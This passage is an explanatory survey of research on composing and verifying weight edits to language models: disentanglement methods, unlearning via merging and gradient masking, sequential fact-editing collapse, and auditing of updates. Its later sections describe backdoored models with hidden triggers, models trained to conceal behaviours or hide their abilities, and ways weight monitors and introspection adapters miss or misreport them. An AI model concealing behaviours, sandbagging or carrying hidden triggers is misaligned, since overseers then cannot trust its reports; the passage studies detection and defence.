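On T5-Large, TaLoS scored 79.1% after addition, almost 4 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Negation was less successful on that model, lowering accuracy on the target tasks from 51.7% to 37.2%, but ordinary task vectors lowered it only to 41.5%. On the largest CLIP model, each TaLoS training step took about a quarter as long as an ordinary one and used 7.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 18.6.

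### Making weight changes orthogonal

OrthoReg, the method proposed in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, adds a different penalty to fine-tuning:

L_ortho = Σₗ ‖ΔWₗᵀΔWₗ − I‖²,

where ΔWₗ is the change to the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix, and the bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of each ΔWₗ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. It requires no data from other tasks and added only 12% to the training time of the largest CLIP model.

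The penalty applies within each edit but is meant to separate the edits for different tasks. The proof connects the two by treating those edits as independent random orthogonal matrices, which are nearly at right angles to each other in high dimensions. It also assumes the linear regime, and that a task's vector points in nearly the same direction as the gradients on that task's inputs. These are strong assumptions, and edits at right angles can still interact, so the measured gains are better evidence for OrthoReg than the proof is.

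The table compares all four methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the eight image tasks. Each cell gives two percentage accuracies from the same study, first for ordinary fine-tuning and then for the method. For negation, lower accuracy is better.

| Method | ViT-B/32, addition | ViT-B/32, negation | ViT-B/32, single task (approximate) | ViT-L/14, addition | ViT-L/14, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
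| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 71.4 → 76.5 | 24.0 → 10.9 | 93 → 90 | 85.1 → 88.5 | 18.0 → 7.9 |
| τJp penalty | 70.4 → 84.5 | 24.0 → 6.7 | 90 → 87 | 84.0 → 90.8 | 18.4 → 3.7 |
| TaLoS | 71.3 → 79.7 | 24.0 → 11.0 | 93 → 88 | 86.1 → 88.4 | 20.6 → 10.7 |
| OrthoReg | 70.3 → 73.4 | 25.1 → 18.6 | 91 → 78 | 84.1 → 88.2 | 18.1 → 16.3 |

The single-task column is calculated from the published figures by dividing accuracy after merging by the share of single-task accuracy that the merge kept. Every method appears to lose some accuracy on individual tasks, and OrthoReg appears to lose the most. With OrthoReg, the merged ViT-L/14 model kept 100% of its single-task accuracy, which the paper interprets as almost no interference. But the same calculation puts that single-task accuracy at about 88%, compared with 94% for ordinary fine-tuning, so merging caused no loss partly because each edit had learned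 less to begin with.

The τJp penalty has the best results in the table, but it is the only method that uses inputs from the other tasks. None of the negation scores comes from a relearning test.

The experiments are small by current standards. The largest model tested with the τJp penalty and OrthoReg is ViT-L/14, which has about 343 million parameters. Tangent-space fine-tuning and TaLoS have been tested on models up to T5-Large. Yoshida and colleagues leave larger language models to future work, for which they suggest an approximate linearisation that takes less compute.

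### Removing one contributor's data exactly

Deleting data doesn't require the effects of edits to add. Suppose n contributors each fine-tune a copy of the same base model on their own data, and a developer averages the resulting weights. To delete contributor j's data, the developer averages the other n − 1 sets of weights. As long as no other contributor's edit depended on j's data, this gives exactly the weights that the procedure would have produced without j.

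*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) applies this idea to as many as 2,500 merged models, more than a hundred times as many as in earlier work on merging. Plain averaging loses accuracy with so many tasks. Other methods recover some of that accuracy by giving each task a mask that selects the weights it uses, but they compute the masks from information about all the tasks, so removing one task means recomputing the masks for all the others. This can take too much computation to be practical.

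The paper's own method, SIFT-Masks, computes each task's mask from that task's data and a random vector of plus and minus signs. The vector doesn't depend on anyone's data, so deleting a contributor leaves the other masks unchanged. SIFT-Masks was 5–80% more accurate than plain merging and needed up to 250 times less computation for unlearning than other merging methods.

The guarantee doesn't cover facts that are also in the base model or another contributor's edit. The method is therefore better suited to deleting personal data on request than to removing dangerous capabilities.

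### Routing gradients during pretraining

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to confine what a model learns in pretraining. Training computes gradients by working backwards through the network, multiplying derivatives along each connection. Gradient routing inserts an extra weight α at each connection, chosen according to the training example:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v).

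Here v is a unit in the network, the sum runs over the units u that v feeds into, and the tildes mark the altered derivatives. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 blocks the example's learning signal from passing back along that connection. The α values don't change the network's output on the example, so the whole network still processes it, but training on it changes only the permitted part.

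Cloud and colleagues remove a capability by adding neurons to chosen layers, directing what the model learns from unwanted examples towards those neurons, and deleting them after training. A few more steps of training on acceptable data then repair the damage caused by the deletion. They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating every story that mentions forests or trees as unwanted.

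A model with two weights, r and s, shows why the deletion can work. Its output is r + s, both weights start at 0, and unwanted examples require an output of 1. Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5, so deleting s leaves half of the unwanted output. If unwanted examples may change only s, training raises s to 1 and leaves r at 0, so deleting s removes all of the unwanted output.

In the same model, unlabelled unwanted examples leave r at 0 once s has reached 1, because the model already gives the right output on them and there is no error to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It works only if the reserved weights take part when the model processes unlabelled data. They compared their method with one that sends each example to one of two separate modules. In that method, unlabelled forest stories trained the module that was meant to stay, so deleting the other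 module removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering (deleting the labelled examples and training on the rest) because of absorption. A filtered model learns normally from every unwanted example that the filter misses. When some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after brief retraining on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

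The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After 32 steps of repair and a brief retraining on two virology documents, the remaining increases were 0.03 for general text and 0.18 for virology. The virology increase means that the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than it did originally. Labelling a few tokens can therefore affect a whole subject, but this reduction is far from removing the capability.

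### Masking the gradients of individual weights

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The earlier method blocks the signal at a unit, which also disrupts learning in the layers before it and still lets unwanted examples change some of the weights that are meant to stay. The new method computes all the gradients normally, then sets some of them to zero. It divides the weights into θ_forget, a small reserved part, and θ_retain, the rest, and treats three kinds of data differently.

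| Training data | Weights used to compute the output | Weights that the data can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | θ_forget only |
| Labelled as acceptable | θ_retain only | θ_retain only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero. The second row matters for additivity because on that data the model trains as though this deletion had already happened, so it learns to work without the reserved weights. Parameter decomposition instead searches an already trained network for parts that aren't needed for a given input.

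Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the unwanted material and reserved for it one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer. To measure how much Spanish leaked into the other weights, they estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need in training to perform equally well on Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, and the final model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.7%, whereas with filtering it would be 100% by definition.

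Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging because a filter that misses a fixed share of harmful documents lets through more of them as the training data grow. But these models were all very small and covered only an eightfold range of sizes, which is a weak basis for predicting leakage in a model thousands of times larger.

### Comparison with filtered data

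The more realistic experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. An automatic classifier gave each article only one topic label, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. Shilov and colleagues compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

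The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It had therefore learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter discards, while retaining less of their biology than the weakly filtered model did. On general subjects it was slightly worse than a model trained on everything, a loss equivalent to training with about 5% less computation. The loss was larger in the bilingual experiment, where, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's English was only as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

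Shilov and colleagues then ran a relearning test, retraining each model on data that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the unwanted subject.

| Method | Retraining steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
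| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The masked model had seen all the biology articles in training, yet it relearned biology about as slowly as models that had not. This may be partly because it was weaker overall, since a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models from earlier checkpoints that were as weak as the masked model on general subjects. In the later stages of retraining, the masked model relearned biology at the same rate as the equally weak model from the weak filter. The safer conclusion is therefore that masking was about as robust as the weak filter, rather than as robust as the strict one. It was still far more robust than RMU, which suppresses knowledge only after the model has learned it.

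All these results are measured in prediction loss. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP or other tests of hazardous knowledge, so nobody has yet shown that masking removes a dangerous skill. Shilov and colleagues also expect masked models, like filtered ones, to be vulnerable to users who put the missing information in the prompt.

### What developers must decide in advance

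To separate a capability during pretraining, developers have to choose it before they know what the model will be able to do. If an unexpected dangerous capability appears later, it has no reserved weights, so they have to use ordinary unlearning or train again. They also have to decide how many weights to reserve and which data to label. Cloud and colleagues found that gradient routing was sensitive to such choices, which made it hard to balance removing a capability against preserving general performance.

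A classifier can miss harmful documents and can also label harmless ones as harmful. Absorption helps only with the first error, because what the model learns from harmless documents labelled as harmful goes into the weights that will be deleted. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. With masking, a developer could leave doubtful documents unlabelled so that the model can still learn from them.

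Skills that draw on both kinds of knowledge are a harder problem, as they are for unlearning. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. Unlabelled documents train all the weights together, so a model may learn to do medical reasoning partly with the reserved biology weights. Deleting those weights would then damage its medical reasoning too. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90% of the non-biology text was unlabelled, so much of what the model learned from that text could have been stored partly in the biology weights.

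A single training run produces two models, which is an advantage over filtering. A developer could give the complete model to vetted biosecurity researchers and release the other to the public. Making several subjects removable would again raise the question of how parts combine, because the language-model experiments each removed only one part. A model that works with either its biology weights or its computer-security weights removed could still fail with both removed, unless training had included that combination.

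## Can a weight edit be verified by checking it piece by piece?

Approving edits one at a time raises the same problem as making several subjects removable. The verifier usually wants to conclude that an edit did what its makers intended, that it changed nothing else important, and that both will still be true after further edits.

The verifier can check an edit's intended effects and side effects by running the edited model, without assuming additivity. The results cover only the inputs tested, and a small change of wording can change the model's answer. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts written as questions and answers. When they reworded the same questions as sentences to complete, the model gave the wrong answer for about 70% of the successful edits.

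A verifier needs additivity for a result to hold after a later edit. The verifier has measured the effect of τ₁ on the base model, but once τ₂ is added, the effect of τ₁ differs from the measured effect by exactly the interaction term.

Even if effects add, edits that each pass a test separately can fail it together. Suppose an edit passes if it raises the log-odds of a dangerous answer by at most 0.5. Ten edits that each raise the log-odds by 0.4 all pass, but together they raise the log-odds by 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55. If effects add, the verifier can calculate this total from the separate test results and reject the combination.

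### The number of untested combinations

Without additivity, edits that each pass a check alone may still fail together, and checking them one at a time leaves every combination untested. Ten edits have 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 combinations of two or more. With 100 edits, there are 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ combinations.

Testing the pairs would be enough if edits interacted only two at a time. The verifier could then predict all the combinations of ten edits from 56 measurements: one of the base model, ten of single edits and 45 of pairs. But three edits can interact even when no two of them do. If each of three edits adds 0.4 to the signal of the earlier threshold unit, the output stays at 0 with any one or two of them and rises to 0.2 with all three.

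These numbers matter most when users can choose their own combinations, as they can with downloadable adapters. A developer who makes ten edits in a fixed order produces only ten edited models and can test each one. Different orders may also need testing. Fixed weight changes have the same sum in any order, but many methods calculate each change from the current state of the model, so the result can depend on the order. Ten such edits allow more than 9.8 million sequences of two or more.

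Components that evaluators judged safe separately have combined into an unsafe model.

### Editing, unlearning and compression in different orders

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of fact editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama-3 8B. They applied each pair of methods in both orders and measured each method's success after both steps.

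The table shows how well edited facts survived, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are calculated from the published figures for the error in the better order and the gap between the orders. Wanda deletes 25% of the weights here, while AWQ and GPTQ round them to 4 bits. The other three are unlearning methods.

| Editing method | Combined with | Edit success, better order | Edit success, worse order |
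|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AWQ | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| MEMIT | Wanda | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| LoRA | Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LoRA | RMU | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With LoRA and gradient ascent, the edits worked perfectly in one order and not at all in the other. Gradient ascent did so much general damage that it probably erased any earlier edits, but later edits could still succeed.

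RMU, by contrast, worked well with all three editing methods. The order in which the methods were applied changed edit success by at most 0.01. On the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, the models scored 28% to 29% in the better order and 29% to 32% in the worse one. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that this is because the edits made small, targeted changes and concerned topics far from the unlearned ones. Approving each change separately might therefore be fairly reliable for some pairs of methods, but each pair has to be tested first.

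Most of these differences did not show up on general benchmarks. For MEMIT and Wanda, the two orders gave the same accuracy to two decimal places on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but edit success differed by 0.24.

Two fixed weight changes can interact strongly and still give the same model in either order, so a pair that works equally well in both orders may still have a nonzero interaction term. Order matters in these experiments because compression rounds or deletes whatever weights it is applied to, and an editing method calculates its change from the current model. A verifier therefore has to approve the steps in the order they will be applied.

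### Long sequences of factual edits

Research on fact editing shows what can happen when thousands of individually successful edits accumulate. The most common methods treat a weight matrix W as a lookup table. A key vector k represents the subject of a fact, and the product Wk should equal a value v that leads the model to the right answer. To change the fact, these methods adjust W so that Wk equals a new value.

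Suppose W is a single row, initially (0, 0), and two facts have the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). W should give 1 on k₁ and −1 on k₂. The smallest change that stores the first fact makes W = (1, 0). The smallest further change that stores the second makes W = (0.04, −1.28). This gives −1 on k₂, as intended, but only 0.04 on k₁. A test of the second fact alone would pass, even though the second edit almost erased the first fact. Solving for both facts together gives W = (1, −2), which stores both correctly.

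The output is linear in W, so interaction plays no part in this loss.

Gupta and colleagues used an editor called ROME to make up to 1,000 edits in sequence to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At first, almost every new edit succeeded, but the model gradually lost earlier ones and became worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose nearly all the edited facts and fail at the other tasks too. These "disabling edits", as Gupta and colleagues call them, moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Editing with MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, also caused gradual and then sudden loss of earlier edits.

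More recent work shows that much of this damage is avoidable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared one-at-a-time editing with joint editing on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. MEMIT and a newer method called AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 sequential edits, but joint editing still worked with 10,000. Joint editing chooses one change Δ to minimise

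λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The columns of K and V are the keys and values of all the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold the knowledge to preserve. The two λs set the balance between the new facts and the preserved knowledge.

Liu and colleagues derived a way to add facts one at a time and get the joint solution at every step. The method keeps a running sum of the products kkᵀ, so it accounts for every earlier key without storing each one. If the keys and values stay fixed, the order of the facts should not affect the final weights, apart from rounding errors.

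They also proved upper bounds on the size of the edited matrix. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits and logarithmically for methods such as AlphaEdit that account for them, but stays constant for the new method. These bounds do not limit the model's behaviour, because two matrices of the same size can produce completely different outputs.

Other methods also withstand more edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the most durable editors all rescale their updates using running statistics from earlier edits. With this rescaling, early edits could even help later ones succeed, and removing it caused immediate collapse. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protected the strongest singular directions of the original matrices,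 which preserved general abilities much better in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

A verifier still has to retest old edits, because the newest ones can work while older ones are lost. In the examples from *HiEdit* (2026), several standard editing methods failed particularly on earlier edits after thousands of later ones. The tests should also resemble real use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports a test of 1,000 sequential edits under more realistic conditions, where one method averaged 40.5% reliability and the others averaged 9.3%.

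### Comparing an update with a known direction

Auditors can also examine the weight difference, θ_edited − θ₀, for signs of a particular behaviour. To do this, they need a direction in weight space that they already associate with the behaviour. Contrastive weight steering, a technique from 2025, finds one by fine-tuning one copy of a model towards the behaviour and another away from it, then subtracting the two task vectors:

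d = τ₊ − τ₋.

The auditor can then calculate the cosine similarity between d and a new update. A high similarity is evidence of the behaviour only if d still has the same effect in the new model. A low similarity is evidence against it only if other ways of training the behaviour also produce updates similar to d.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested a related method on 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A classifier used the size and shape of each update and its alignment with the average harmless adapter. It perfectly separated harmless adapters from those trained by preference optimisation to favour worse responses (AUC 1.00).

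Paul then tried the classifier on adapters made by writing a steering direction directly into the weights. It rated all of them as healthier than every adapter trained by preference optimisation, giving an AUC of 0.00. A monitor calibrated on one training method can therefore give confident but wrong results on another.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Paul made the harmless adapters by ordinary fine-tuning, so the classifier may have learned to detect preference optimisation instead of harm, and the test set contained only 11 adapters. The second result is flawed too, because the steering adapters made the model produce repetitive nonsense. The best evidence that the geometry is related to behaviour is a rank correlation of 0.72, across 24 adapters, between the classifier's score and how often the model complied with harmful requests.

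### Monitoring without a known direction

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduces WeightWatch, a monitor that requires no examples of the unwanted behaviour. For each of two matrices in every layer, it finds the 20 strongest singular directions of the weight change. While the model runs, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags any input that produces a similarity outside the range seen so far.

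The method has a bound on its false-alarm rate. A harmless input falls outside the range for one direction only if it gives the highest or lowest value among all n inputs so far, which has a probability of about 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the bound is about 0.26%. The bound assumes that future harmless inputs resemble past ones.

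Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They also tested whether it could recognise questions about topics a model had supposedly unlearned.

| Change made by fine-tuning | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a LoRA adapter, four trigger types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
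| Backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a fifth trigger type | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor from reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge with RMU | 36% | 0.7% |
| Suppression of harmful content with circuit breakers | 95% | 0.9% |

They attribute the 67% to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, and got a much better result with different words.

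These are high detection rates for a method that uses no information about the attack. However, they apply only to the first time a trigger appears. A flagged input widens the normal range, so the monitor may miss the same trigger the next time. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to audit models before deployment, by reading the conversations that gave the most extreme values. Such an audit can find a behaviour only if it occurs in the sampled conversations.

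Combining several edits also makes auditing harder, because the auditor sees only their sum. A weak edit's direction may rank among the top 20 on its own but drop out when the edit is combined with a stronger one. The sum's directions can also mix those of the separate edits. An auditor who has each edit separately could monitor its directions, but would have to assume that they still indicate the same behaviours in the combined model.

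### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it has changed. They produced thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes and trained a single adapter to describe each change correctly. In one test, each model had been fine-tuned to bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. On a scale from 1 to 5, new versions of Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 for describing their topic with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

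The adapter is itself a second edit. If a is the adapter and τ the change under investigation, the answer comes from a model with weights θ₀ + τ + a. If effects on logits added exactly, then

f(θ₀ + τ + a) − f(θ₀ + a) = f(θ₀ + τ) − f(θ₀),

so the adapter would shift the scores of every fine-tuned model by the same amount. It could bring out differences that τ already makes to the scores for that question, but it couldn't translate a change in some other behaviour into words. These audits therefore probably rely on interaction between the adapter and the update, and on that interaction staying similar for new kinds of update.

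In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the adapter trained on hidden topics did poorly on a different kind of change. It scored 1.25 at summarising news that other models had learned, barely above the 1.00 from asking directly. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret codes themselves, but it found none in 100 attempts with each of five base models. They warn that the adapter could also interfere with the change it is meant to describe.

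In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got broader results with a 70-billion-parameter model and more varied training data. They used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified 59% of the behaviours with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

False alarms are a serious problem for this method. For two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of the adapter's responses mentioned this behaviour, as did 15.8% of its responses for similar models without it. If one audited model in ten hid its abilities, a single response reporting the behaviour would be correct only about 19% of the time. An auditor can compare rates over many responses, but Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often falsely reports behaviours from its training data,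 especially when they apply it to the base model.

The method also depends on what was already in the base model. The adapter mentioned two hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses when they were added after its training, but in 8% and 10% when they were in the base model throughout its training. An adapter trained on an already edited model may therefore fail to report the earlier edits.

All these behaviours were deliberate, but a verifier also needs to find unintended changes. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public adapters and measured how each one changed its base model's responses to 1,523 harmful requests. They then trained models to report whether an adapter had made them safer, riskier or neither. For new adapters and new categories of harm, their best method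 was right 56.3% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 51.9% on Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%.

The method gives the introspection adapter the output of the base weights and the output of the update as separate inputs at each layer. Another version received only their sum. On the harder task of also reporting the size of the change, separate inputs scored 32.5 and the sum scored 17.5 on a measure that weights all answers equally. The two outputs always add exactly within a single layer, but once they have been added, it is harder to tell which part came from the edit.

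### What a verifier can do now

The most reliable approach is to test the exact model that users will receive, with every edit at its final strength and after any compression. The results then include all the interactions that occur on the tested inputs, so the verifier doesn't have to predict them. Testing each edit separately still helps find the cause of a failure.

The tests should include raw prompts as well as prompts in the training template, because the template can hide interaction. Zhu and colleagues recommend raw prompts from every kind of input the model will receive in use. They also recommend comparing the merge with a matched control, a second merge that shares one of the edits, with all edits rescaled to the same length. The difference between the two merges is easier to interpret than a single interaction ratio, since nobody knows what ratio is acceptable.

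A comparison may find no clear difference only because it is too noisy to detect one. Zhu and colleagues therefore called two merges equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within 2 percentage points of zero, both overall and for every training run. Their noisy results on HumanEval+ did not meet this standard. They suggest using such benchmarks to decide whether a model is good enough to release, but not to measure interaction.

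If users can choose among the edits, the verifier should also search for the worst combination. Ten edits can be combined in 1,013 ways, counting only combinations of two or more, so testing each combination for one minute takes about 17 hours. With more edits, an automated search can adjust the strengths α₁, …, αₙ to maximise a measure of harm. A targeted search is worthwhile because, in parameter decomposition, it exposed failures that random combinations had missed. If the search finds no failure, that is evidence only about the combinations and prompts it reached.

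The verifier has to repeat these tests after every new edit, for the earlier edits as well as the new one. Retesting every fact edited so far after each of 1,000 edits would take 500,500 checks, but a random sample is often enough. If 300 randomly chosen old edits all still work, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% have failed. A sudden jump in the size of the weight change is an easily computed warning of a disabling edit, and saving a copy of the model before each edit makes it possible to undo the damage.

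### What a guarantee would require

To approve edits separately with a real guarantee, the verifier would need a bound on the interaction term that holds for every relevant input, |I(x)| ≤ ε. With more than two edits, one can add them in order and apply the bound at each step, where I_k is the interaction between edit k and the sum of all the edits before it. The steps combine exactly:

f(θ₀ + τ₁ + … + τₙ) − f(θ₀) = Σₖ [f(θ₀ + τₖ) − f(θ₀)] + I₂ + … + Iₙ.

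If each I_k is at most ε in size, the combined model differs from the additive prediction by at most (n − 1)ε. Suppose ten edits each raise the log-odds of a dangerous answer by at most 0.1 on every relevant input, and ε is 0.05. Together they can raise the log-odds by at most 10 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, which multiplies the odds by about 4.3. The verifier can then decide whether that is acceptable. If users can choose which edits to combine, the ε bound must hold for every partial sum they could create.

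The earlier bound K‖a‖‖b‖ has the right form, but K must be the greatest curvature over all relevant inputs as well as over the weights between the edits. Nobody has a useful value of K for a large language model. Worst-case calculations tend to be far too pessimistic because they multiply together the largest possible effects of all the layers. If each of 30 layers could at most double a disturbance, the calculation would have to allow for it to grow by a factor of about a billion.

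Testing random prompts can't establish the bound either. If 3,000 random prompts produce no failures, the verifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.1%. That is almost no evidence against a trigger that appears in one prompt in a billion, or against failures that an attacker could find by searching. Zhu and colleagues accordingly describe their measurements as diagnostics, not safety guarantees.

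Some model designs guarantee a bound on the interaction between edits. For example, a model trained and run in linearised form has an interaction term of exactly zero in its outputs, for any input and any number of edits. But the verifier would still need to bound each edit's individual effect on every relevant input, and that problem is also unsolved for large language models.
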